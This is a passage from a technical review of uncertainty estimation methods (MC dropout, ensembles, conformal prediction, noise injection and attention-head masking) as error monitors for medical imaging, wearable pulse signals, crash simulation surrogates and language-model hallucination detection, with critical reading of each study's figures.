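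The last method, pairwise Dice, worked best. It averages the Dice score over every pair of outlines, which means 45 pairs for ten stochastic passes. If two outlines of a small tumour contain 100 pixels each and share 40, their Dice score is 0.40. Two outlines of a kidney that contain 10,000 pixels each and share 9,800 score 0.98. Pairwise Dice therefore gives the tumour much lower confidence, even though its outlines differ on only 120 pixels and the kidney outlines differ on 400.

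Pairwise Dice with an ensemble of five networks had the best overall rank, and pairwise Dice with MC dropout was a close second. MC dropout needed only one trained network and used ten passes on most collections. On the kidney and lung scans, the ensemble with pairwise Dice had an AURC more than 0.1 lower than a single network with averaged uncertainty. That is equivalent to raising the average Dice score of accepted scans by more than 0.1, but part of the gain came from the ensembles' more accurate outlines.

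Zenk and colleagues left MC dropout out of their comparison of ways to combine pixel scores, so the evidence against averaging comes from single networks and ensembles, although the problem with edges should affect MC dropout too. They used the Dice score to measure both confidence and risk, which could have favoured pairwise Dice, but the ranking was much the same when they measured risk by the distance between the outlines. The order of ensembles and MC dropout is less certain, because two earlier studies by another group found MC dropout better.

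Pairwise Dice cannot catch errors that all the outlines share. In one kidney scan, the ensemble's members all outlined the same masses outside the kidneys, so the monitor would have accepted the mistake. The score can also differ greatly from the true Dice score, as it did on some lung scans. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using scans with known outlines, instead of accepting every scan above an arbitrary pairwise Dice such as 0.9.

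### Pulse signals with artefacts

Smartwatches can detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, by shining light on the skin to record the pulse. Large studies of Apple, Huawei and Fitbit devices found many false positives. Movement is a major cause because it can distort the signal to look like an irregular pulse. An uncertainty monitor could suppress doubtful alerts or prompt the wearer to record an electrocardiogram.

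Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, trained two detectors on wrist recordings from 34 patients. One is a convolutional network that uses the pulse signal itself, and the other is a small network that uses measures of irregularity and signal quality. They tested both on 260,000 simulated signals of 25 seconds each, most with an artefact lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds.

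For MC dropout, they ran 50 passes and calculated the predictive entropy. They set no threshold and reported only averages over groups of signals, so their results don't show whether the uncertain signals were the ones the detectors got wrong. Average entropy rose with the dropout rate in both detectors. It changed less with the length of the artefact in the convolutional network.

The averages show that one entropy threshold could not work for both detectors. The small network had lower average entropy with 12 seconds of distortion from a shifting device than the convolutional network had on clean signals, even though it detected only 63% of atrial fibrillation cases while the convolutional network detected 92%.

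The study's largest reductions in false positives came from another method, conformal prediction. It uses cases with known answers to set a minimum for how well a label must fit, then returns every label that meets it. Here the result can be fibrillation, no fibrillation, both or neither, and Sološenko and colleagues treated the last two as uncertain. Discarding these results removed 36% to 64% of the small network's false positives, but only 6% to 12% of the convolutional network's.

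The convolutional network often made errors with high confidence. When a shifting device distorted 12 seconds of the signal, the network detected only 40% of atrial fibrillation cases, but conformal prediction marked just 6% of the signals as uncertain. Most of the missed cases would so have passed without a warning. Dropout might have flagged more of them, but we can't tell from the averages.

### Error bars for a simulated crash

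Car makers simulate crashes to see how far the impact will push the car's body into the passenger compartment. These simulations are slow, so engineers train networks, known as surrogates, to imitate them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a network can also provide reliable error bars. It compared Concrete Dropout, which learns the dropout rates, with a network whose last layer is a Gaussian process.

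The data came from 150 crash simulations in which the thickness of 33 parts varied by up to 20%. Tangsali and colleagues trained the network on 135 simulations, used eight to choose among versions saved during training and to rescale the error bars, and kept seven for the final test. The rescaling is like the correction for injected dropout described earlier, but with a separate factor for each moment of the crash.

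The table gives the results at 185 points around the driver and front passenger. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction and should contain 95% of the true values.

| | Concrete Dropout, 32 passes | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (RMSE) | 30.5 mm | 59.5 mm |
| Average standard deviation, raw | 10.1 mm | 44.7 mm |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, raw | 46.4% | 83.1% |
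| Average standard deviation, rescaled | 31.9 mm | 49.5 mm |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, rescaled | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The raw dropout intervals were far too narrow, containing fewer than half of the true values. After rescaling, they contained slightly more than they should, and their average half-width rose from 20 mm to about 63 mm. The coverage figures draw on thousands of points and moments, but from only seven crashes. Errors within one crash tend to be correlated, so a different seven could give a noticeably different result.

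Average coverage was good, but in the two of seven crashes where the car's rebound dominated the movement, the dropout network's error was 1.77 times as large as in the other five, while its rescaled spread was 17% smaller. This matters more for a monitor than average coverage does, because a monitor that flagged the crashes with the widest error bars would have tended to miss these two. The spread did give some indication of where in the car the errors were, with a rank correlation of 0.35 across the whole structure.

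Tangsali and colleagues trained the dropout network for 200 rounds but used the version saved after round 30, because it predicted the eight validation crashes most accurately. The learned dropout rates kept changing after that round, so choosing a version for its accuracy also affected the spread of its predictions. An engineer who uses learned rates would have to check the error bars again after switching to a different saved version.

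### Choosing which designs to simulate in full

Tangsali and colleagues also tested a task closer to how an alarm would be used. A surrogate predicts the air pressure on a car body, and engineers run a full simulation only for the designs with the most uncertain predictions. They trained the networks on fastbacks, which are cars with a sloping rear, and tested them on fastbacks, notchbacks and estate cars. MC dropout again used learned dropout rates, this time with 20 passes.

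| | MC dropout | Deep ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of raw 95% intervals, fastbacks | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Coverage after rescaling, fastbacks | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Coverage after rescaling, estate cars | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Increase in pressure error, fastbacks to estate cars | 18% | 35% |
| Increase in pressure spread, fastbacks to estate cars | 3% | 11% |
| AUROC for recognising notchbacks | 0.451 | 0.562 |
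| AUROC for recognising estate cars | 0.650 | 0.883 |

Rescaling on fastbacks worked well for other fastbacks and fairly well for estate cars. But the spread of both methods grew much less than their errors. Rescaling cannot correct this because it multiplies the spread by the same factor for every body style. The ensemble was much better at recognising estate cars, but neither method reliably recognised notchbacks.

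Tangsali and colleagues ranked designs for review by their average pressure spread and measured the error among the designs that remained. Sending the most uncertain designs for full simulation reduced this error modestly, with no clear difference between MC dropout and the ensemble. They varied the share of designs sent for review instead of setting an alarm threshold, so the study has no false-alarm rate either.

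Engineers usually need to know the drag, which the software calculates by adding up pressure and friction over the whole body. Neither method's uncertainty about drag consistently tracked the drag errors. Errors at different points can cancel in the sum, and a bias that affects every design equally creates no differences in error for a score to rank. An engineer choosing designs by drag would therefore have to test the score on drag itself, even if it works for pressure.

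## Do these monitors work for language models?

Altering a language model while it runs can help find its wrong answers, but the gains so far are mostly small, and several studies don't compare against the alternative that takes the least compute. Small language models trained as classifiers usually have dropout layers, so MC dropout works much as it does for image models. Many large models that generate text have no dropout layers, so researchers add noise to the models' internal values or mask attention heads instead.

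Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer updates these lists in two stages. First, several attention heads, each with its own weighting, collect information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. A classifier converts the final values into class probabilities. A text-writing model converts them into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

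### Nineteen fine-tuned transformers

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, tested 19 pretrained transformers with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 800 examples and tested it on 200 others. Half of the examples asked whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was right, and the other half asked whether a sentence was the right continuation of an everyday scene.

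They ran 100 stochastic passes at each of several dropout rates. At the common rate of 0.1, 10 of the 19 models were less accurate than they were with dropout off. The table gives the five largest drops in accuracy.

| | Accuracy, dropout off | Accuracy, dropout at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, already trained on similar questions | 0.735 | 0.497 |
| ALBERT | 0.640 | 0.489 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 |
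| ELECTRA | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| SpanBERT | 0.745 | 0.701 |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that developers should avoid MC dropout with models specialised for one task. But the average loss across all 19 models was only about 1.4 percentage points, and the worst results may have another cause. It is unclear whether each dropout setting had its own fine-tuning run. One passage in the paper describes training a model and then evaluating it at all five settings, while another describes changing the dropout rates before loading the pretrained model.

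If the runs were separate, RoBERTa may have failed to learn the task in the run with dropout. Its accuracy was 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.031 between passes, close to the 0.5 and 0.035 expected from tossing a coin for each of the 200 test examples. A model that had learned the task and then lost a tenth of its units would probably keep some of its accuracy. ALBERT's results also varied between passes when dropout was supposedly off, so some randomness must have remained in that test.

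The accuracies also understate what MC dropout can do, because Caiado and Hahsler averaged the accuracies of the 100 passes instead of averaging their probabilities. If three passes each miss a different one of three questions, their average accuracy is 67%, but a majority vote gets all three right.

Raising the dropout rates to 0.6 reduced average accuracy from 0.804 to 0.533 on the passage questions, but only from 0.508 to 0.497 on the everyday scenes. Guessing would score 0.5 on the everyday scenes, so the models were already close to chance at 0.508. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for Caiado and Hahsler's suggestion that reasoning withstands dropout better than memory.

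The study measures stability by the standard deviation of accuracy between passes, which reveals little about individual answers. Two passes can each get 140 of the 200 examples right and still give different answers to dozens of them. A standard deviation of zero, as for GPT-Neo, could mean that dropout never changed an answer, or that the software never switched it on. The study doesn't test whether the answers on which the passes disagreed were more often wrong, so it can't show whether dropout works as a monitor for these models.

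### Twenty passes through a hallucination detector

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a DeBERTa model to detect hallucinations in text written by other models. The detector takes a source, a prompt and a response, and estimates the probability that the response is a hallucination. They tested it on 4,500 responses from HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated responses on request.

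Averaging 20 stochastic passes raised accuracy to 93.2%, from 91.3% with one ordinary pass, which is about 85 fewer mistakes. Both versions used the same trained weights, so the averaging caused the gain. But the AUROC for separating hallucinated from faithful responses rose only from 0.977 to 0.978. The extra passes therefore mostly moved responses across the decision threshold and hardly improved their ranking. A better threshold for the single pass might have achieved part of the gain.

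Dropout here improves a detector that monitors another model, but that doesn't establish whether it also reveals when the detector itself is wrong. Chundru and Biswas say the spread is high on ambiguous responses, but they don't count how many of the highest-spread responses the detector got wrong. They also gave a second classifier the spread, the two probability estimates, and a measure of similarity between source and response. That classifier was no more accurate than the average of the passes and had a lower AUROC, 0.960. The similarity measure was nearly useless and probably caused the decline, so we can't tell from this result whether the spread helped.

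The single-pass detector had an AUROC of 0.515 on claims from biomedical research, which is close to chance. These claims would have been a good test of whether the spread rises on unfamiliar material, but Chundru and Biswas report no MC dropout results for them.

### Feeding the spread back into attention

*UAT-LITE* uses dropout to change how a fine-tuned classifier processes text, in addition to averaging its outputs. It runs ten stochastic passes and measures how much each token's embedding varies between them. In each pass, it uses the variation seen so far to adjust the attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another:

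adjusted score = score · exp(−λu)

Here u is the variation for a token and λ sets the strength of the adjustment, which is meant to reduce the influence of unstable tokens. In the default version, though, u belongs to the token collecting information, so all of its attention scores shrink by the same factor. Suppose a token's scores for two others are 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The token now spreads its attention more evenly, regardless of which of the other two is unstable.

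It is also doubtful that u measures uncertainty. The earlier formula for a linear unit implies that, at a dropout rate of 0.1, an embedding value of size c has a standard deviation of c/3. The variation should therefore mostly reflect the size of a token's embedding values, which has no obvious connection to the model's uncertainty about the token.

The table gives results for BERT, an early transformer. The calibration errors are averages over three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive. The last two columns give AURC, where lower is better.

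| | Calibration error | AURC, MNLI | AURC, SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.319 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.315 |
| UAT-LITE, 10 passes | 0.096 | 0.148 | 0.318 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.319 |

UAT-LITE lowered the average calibration error by 10%, about half the 20% stated in the paper's abstract. Plain MC dropout with the same number of passes lowered it by 17%, and temperature scaling lowered it by about two-thirds with almost no extra computation. Neither dropout method was better than one pass at rejecting doubtful answers on MNLI, and both were only slightly better on SQuAD 2.0.

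UAT-LITE also took 1,427 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 texts, 22.7 times as long as the 63 milliseconds for a single pass. The paper recommends it for offline work or for inputs that a faster check has already flagged as doubtful.

### Large models without dropout

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* that many popular large language models, including Meta's Llama family, have no dropout layers. This is probably because dropout is meant to prevent overfitting. A large model may train on trillions of tokens and see most texts only once or a few times, so it has little chance to overfit. Switching off units during training would slow its learning for little benefit.

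Dropout at test time therefore has to be injected into networks that never learned to work with missing units. Liu and colleagues tried this on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Accuracy fell from 70.11% to 67.50% when they dropped 1% of the outputs of the higher feed-forward blocks. When they instead made small random additions to the values, accuracy was 70.83%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout is more harmful because it can remove an important unit entirely, whereas noise preserves most of the unit's information. The comparison doesn't establish this because it didn't control for the size of the two alterations, and a lower dropout rate might have preserved accuracy. Liu and colleagues also report only accuracy for dropout, so it is unknown whether dropout would have detected errors better or worse than noise.

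### Why sampled text measures something else

A language model can give different answers to the same question without any structural change, because it can draw each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. The temperature, which divides the logits as in temperature scaling, controls how much the answers vary. Many hallucination detectors sample several answers to a question and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

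The network is identical each time, so this disagreement comes only from the random choice of tokens. Suppose a model answers a question with one word and gives "garden" a probability of 0.6 and "bedroom" 0.4. Ten sampled answers would contain "garden" about six times and "bedroom" about four. For a one-word answer, sampling only estimates probabilities that a single pass gives exactly. Sampling is more useful for longer answers, because a model can phrase the same claim in many ways, and no single pass gives the total probability of a meaning.

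Altering the network tests whether its probabilities are stable. Every altered copy might give "garden" a probability of about 0.6, or some might give it 0.99 and others 0.06, as with inputs A and B in the earlier example. Text sampled from the unaltered model looks the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues describe sampled text as capturing mainly aleatoric uncertainty and an altered network as capturing epistemic uncertainty. The claim about sampled text is too simple, because epistemic uncertainty can also make samples disagree. If a model hasn't learned an obscure person's date of birth, it may spread its probability over many dates, and its sampled answers will differ even though only one date is correct. The claim about altered networks has the problem described earlier for dropout, since nobody has fitted the distribution of the noise to the training data.

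### Noise injection step by step

Liu and colleagues combine the two sources of variation. For each question, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, one for each value in a layer's hidden representation. Each number lies between 0 and a maximum α, with every value in that range equally likely.
2. Start writing an answer, and add the same list of numbers to the feed-forward values in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token.
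3. Choose each token at random from the altered model's probabilities, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat with new random numbers until there are ten answers.
5. Extract the final answer from each text and compute the entropy of the answers.
6. Flag the question if the entropy is above a threshold.

If seven of the ten texts end with the answer 3, two with 4 and one with 5, the entropy is about 1.16 bits. Ten identical answers would give 0. For free-form answers, the method first groups those with similar meanings.

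Using one list of numbers for a whole answer means that the same altered model writes all of it. Using the same list in every altered layer also helps, because each layer adds its result to the existing values, so independent noise in different layers partly cancels out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with independent noise in each layer and 0.827 with shared noise.

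All the numbers in the list are positive because the values they alter are skewed to one side of zero. Positive noise shifts every copy in the same direction on average, but a shift they share can't make the copies disagree. On CSQA, noise centred on zero worked nearly as well as positive noise (AUROC 0.723 against 0.728, compared with 0.707 for no noise), so the benefit doesn't depend on the shift.

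### What noise adds to sampling

The table gives the AUROC for detecting questions where the most common of the ten answers was wrong. In each cell, the first figure is for sampling alone and the second for sampling with noise. TriviaQA is a large set of trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

| | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 0.514, 0.571 | 0.590, 0.617 | 0.687, 0.694 |
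| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.765, 0.827 | 0.707, 0.728 | 0.774, 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 0.659, 0.725 | 0.751, 0.766 | 0.820, 0.820 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.759, 0.785 | 0.765, 0.796 | 0.759, 0.778 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.716, 0.761 | 0.706, 0.716 | 0.740, 0.751 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.772, 0.793 | 0.676, 0.691 | 0.734, 0.751 |

Noise helped in every case except Phi-3-mini on TriviaQA, where it made no difference. The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of noise accumulates over the steps of a worked solution, whereas a trivia answer has only a few tokens. Accuracy hardly changed where they report it (23.6% without noise and 24.1% with it for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K), so changes in which answers were wrong can't explain much of the gain.

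Noise and a higher temperature both make answers more varied, but Liu and colleagues found that noise improved AUROC on GSM8K beyond what temperature alone achieved. Without noise, AUROC levelled off between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 raised it further. The entropy from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 across questions with the entropy from sampling alone, so the two sources of variation overlap considerably but are not interchangeable.

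The size of the gain depends partly on tuning. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset, using validation questions with known answers. When they tuned it once for Llama 3.2 across all three datasets, the AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.827 to 0.799, which removed almost half of the improvement. Which layers received the noise mattered less. For a Llama 2 model on CSQA, noise in the lower, middle, upper or all layers gave an AUROC between 0.691 and 0.707, compared with 0.676 without noise.

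Other changes can help as much as noise. For the 7B Llama 2 on TriviaQA, noise raised the AUROC of the answers' entropy from 0.740 to 0.751, but a score based on the probabilities of the sampled tokens reached 0.793 without noise. For Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, almost the same as the 0.785 from noise. Shuffling requires no access to the model's internals.

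Adding noise takes no noticeable extra time if a developer is already sampling ten answers, but sampling ten answers means generating ten times as much text as writing one. Liu and colleagues don't compare the method with the probability that the model gives to a single answer, which is available without extra computation.

### Masking heads in one layer

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, include that comparison. Their method, called ASMI, avoids writing several answers. It tests how strongly one answer depends on particular attention heads:

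1. The unaltered model writes an answer, always choosing the most probable token.
2. The software runs the question and answer through the lower 60% or so of the layers once and stores the results.
3. It makes 40 altered copies of the rest of the model. In each copy, every attention head in the first of the remaining layers has a 15% chance of being off.
4. Each copy reads the same answer and gives its own probabilities for every token, based on the tokens before it.
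5. The software computes the mutual information between the copies at each token and averages it over the answer.

Using a fixed answer prevents differences in wording between sampled texts from affecting the score. It also saves time, because a transformer can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to generate a new answer one token at a time.

All the models had 32 heads per layer, so a mask switches off about five on average. Kim and colleagues chose the rate and the number of copies to meet two limits. They wanted at most a 5% chance that some head would stay on in every copy, because the score would not reflect any dependence on that head. They also wanted no more than eight heads off at once in most copies, because earlier work had found that removing a quarter of the heads does little harm but removing more makes performance collapse.

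Copies can disagree about a token without disagreeing about the answer, for example when some prefer "sleep" and others "sleeping". The main version of the method therefore reduces the weight of such cases:

score = (1/n) Σ_t I_t (1 − A_t)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, I_t is the mutual information at token t, and A_t is the similarity in meaning between the tokens that the copies prefer. If I_t is 0.5 and A_t is 0.9, the token contributes 0.05 to the sum. If the copies instead divide between "garden" and "bedroom" and A_t is 0.3, it contributes 0.35.

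### Where head masking helps

Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion each. In three of the four datasets, the prompt contained the information needed to answer. CoQA's questions are about stories, SQuAD's are about Wikipedia passages, and BabiQA's are about where a person is after a series of moves. The fourth, TriviaQA, again required the models to answer from memory. Kim and colleagues scored the answers with an automatic measure, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct.

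The main metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which compares the benefit of rejecting answers by a score with the benefit of rejecting the worst answers first. It is 1 if the score ranks the answers perfectly and 0 for random rejection. Each cell in the table gives the figures for sequence probability, semantic entropy and head masking, in that order. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

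| | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.45, 0.46, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.29 | 0.48, 0.54, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.72, 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.53, 0.53, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.66 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.53, 0.55, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.47, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.71 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.52, 0.54, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.80, 0.83 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 |

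Head masking did best with the two Qwen3 models on CoQA and BabiQA. The largest apparent gain, for Llama 2 on SQuAD, is misleading because 28.5% of that model's answers were blank, which badly distorted the sequence probability.

The full comparison had 17 baselines, including self-assessment by the model and scores computed from unaltered attention weights. The best of three versions of head masking scored higher than the best baseline in eight of the 12 cases where the prompt contained the answer, but only three of these differences were statistically significant. In the other four cases, it was significantly worse. None of the baselines used dropout or noise, so the study doesn't show whether head masking is better than other ways of altering a model.

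Answering a CoQA question took 4.1 seconds alone, 6.4 with head masking and 8.7 with semantic entropy, which samples answers. On SQuAD, which has shorter inputs, the times were 0.75, 2.5 and 2.2 seconds, so semantic entropy was slightly faster than head masking. Head masking was also more repeatable. When Kim and colleagues redrew the random masks five times, the rejection ratio varied by 0.004, compared with 0.014 to 0.041 for methods that sample answers.

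### Does masking add anything to confidence?

As Kalita and Singh argued for images, a perturbation is useful only if it separates right from wrong answers that the ordinary pass does not separate. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Qwen3 models by removing the part of the masking score that was predictable from sequence probability and ordinary entropy, then measuring how well the remainder detected errors.

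| | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 0.589 | 0.603 |
| CoQA | 0.549 | 0.517 |
| SQuAD | 0.550 and 0.501 | 0.543 |
| TriviaQA | 0.495 | 0.511 |

These figures are AUROCs, and the two for SQuAD come from separate random draws of the masks. Masking seems to add a little information when the answer is in the prompt. Combining it with the two ordinary scores raised the AUROC for errors by at most 0.02.

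The added information was more useful among confident answers. On BabiQA, the 4B Qwen3 model's confident answers were wrong 31% of the time when masking disturbed them and 10% of the time when it did not. In one example, the model and most copies answered "bedroom", but a minority of copies gave the correct answer, "garden".

Kim and colleagues then kept the half of the answers with the highest sequence probability and rejected half of those, using either the masking score or ordinary entropy.

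| | Error rate before rejection | After rejecting by masking | After rejecting by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

The reductions on BabiQA and CoQA look large, but each was measured on the 250 answers that remained. On BabiQA, masking left 14 errors and entropy left 23. The system had to reject three-quarters of all answers to reach these rates. The table omits the simplest alternative, raising the threshold on sequence probability until only a quarter of the answers remain. When Kim and colleagues trained a selector on sequence probability and entropy, adding the masking score made no clear difference at coverages of 70% to 90%.

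Averaging the copies added little, because the entropy of their average probabilities ranked the answers almost exactly as the entropy of one ordinary pass did, with rank correlations of 0.967 to 0.995. As with images, plain mutual information did no better than this entropy on CoQA or BabiQA. Only the version of it that discounts similar words did better.

### Where head masking fails

Kim and colleagues predicted that head masking would fail on TriviaQA. Earlier research suggests that transformers store facts mainly in their feed-forward blocks, while certain attention heads carry information from the prompt to the answer. Masking heads should therefore reveal when an answer is only weakly linked to the prompt, but help little in judging whether a remembered fact is correct. On TriviaQA, head masking did worse than sequence probability for three of the four models and equalled it for Mistral.

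Masking also affected answers from memory. When Kim and colleagues switched off the eight most important heads for the tokens with the highest mutual information, the prediction changed for 63% of those tokens on TriviaQA, compared with 43% on CoQA. Among the 4B Qwen3's confident answers on TriviaQA, the error rate was 28 percentage points higher for answers that masking disturbed than for those it did not. But sequence probability and ordinary entropy already accounted for this difference, so masking added no information about errors.

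They also removed the passages from the SQuAD prompts, so that the 4B Qwen3 had to answer the same questions from memory. Head masking trailed sequence probability by 0.034 with the passages and by 0.054 without them, and only the second gap was statistically significant. This is weak support for the explanation, because the difference between the two gaps is small compared with their margins of error. The two conditions are also hard to compare, because nearly all the answers were wrong without the passages.

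Masking hardly changed Llama 2's predictions on BabiQA, whether they were right or wrong, and the average mutual information was 0.002 in both cases. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.60, compared with 0.75 for sequence probability. With the 8B Qwen3, the average was 0.017 for right answers and 0.045 for wrong ones. A developer could take a very low average as a sign, before labelling any answers, that the method won't work on a particular model. Kim and colleagues suggest this use, but the Llama 2 result is their only evidence for it.

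### Noise in the weights

A third approach alters the weights. TokUR, a 2025 method that Kim and colleagues describe, adds noise to the weight matrices of the attention layers and treats the noisy copies as draws from a posterior. This is closer to the Bayesian argument for MC dropout than head masking is, and like that argument, it depends on whether the noise resembles the real uncertainty about the weights.

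Liu and colleagues argue that noise in the weights has much the same effect as noise in the values. If every weight leading into a unit changes by the same amount ε, the unit's input changes by

ε Σ_j h_j

where the h_j are the values arriving from the previous layer. Adding a constant to the unit would have the same effect, provided the sum is similar from one input to the next. The argument is narrower than it sounds, because noise usually changes each weight by a different amount. The change in the unit's input is then Σ_j ε_j h_j. If the ε_j are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, this change has a standard deviation of σ√(Σ_j h_j²), so inputs that produce larger values receive larger disturbances. Noise added directly to the values has the same size for every input.

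Software that adds noise to the activations can generate ten answers in one batch with the same weights, using different noise for each answer. If it adds noise to the weights instead, each answer needs its own altered weights and a separate pass.

All these methods require access to the model's internals. A developer who can only send prompts to a company's model has to rely on sampled answers, altered prompts or, where the company provides them, token probabilities.
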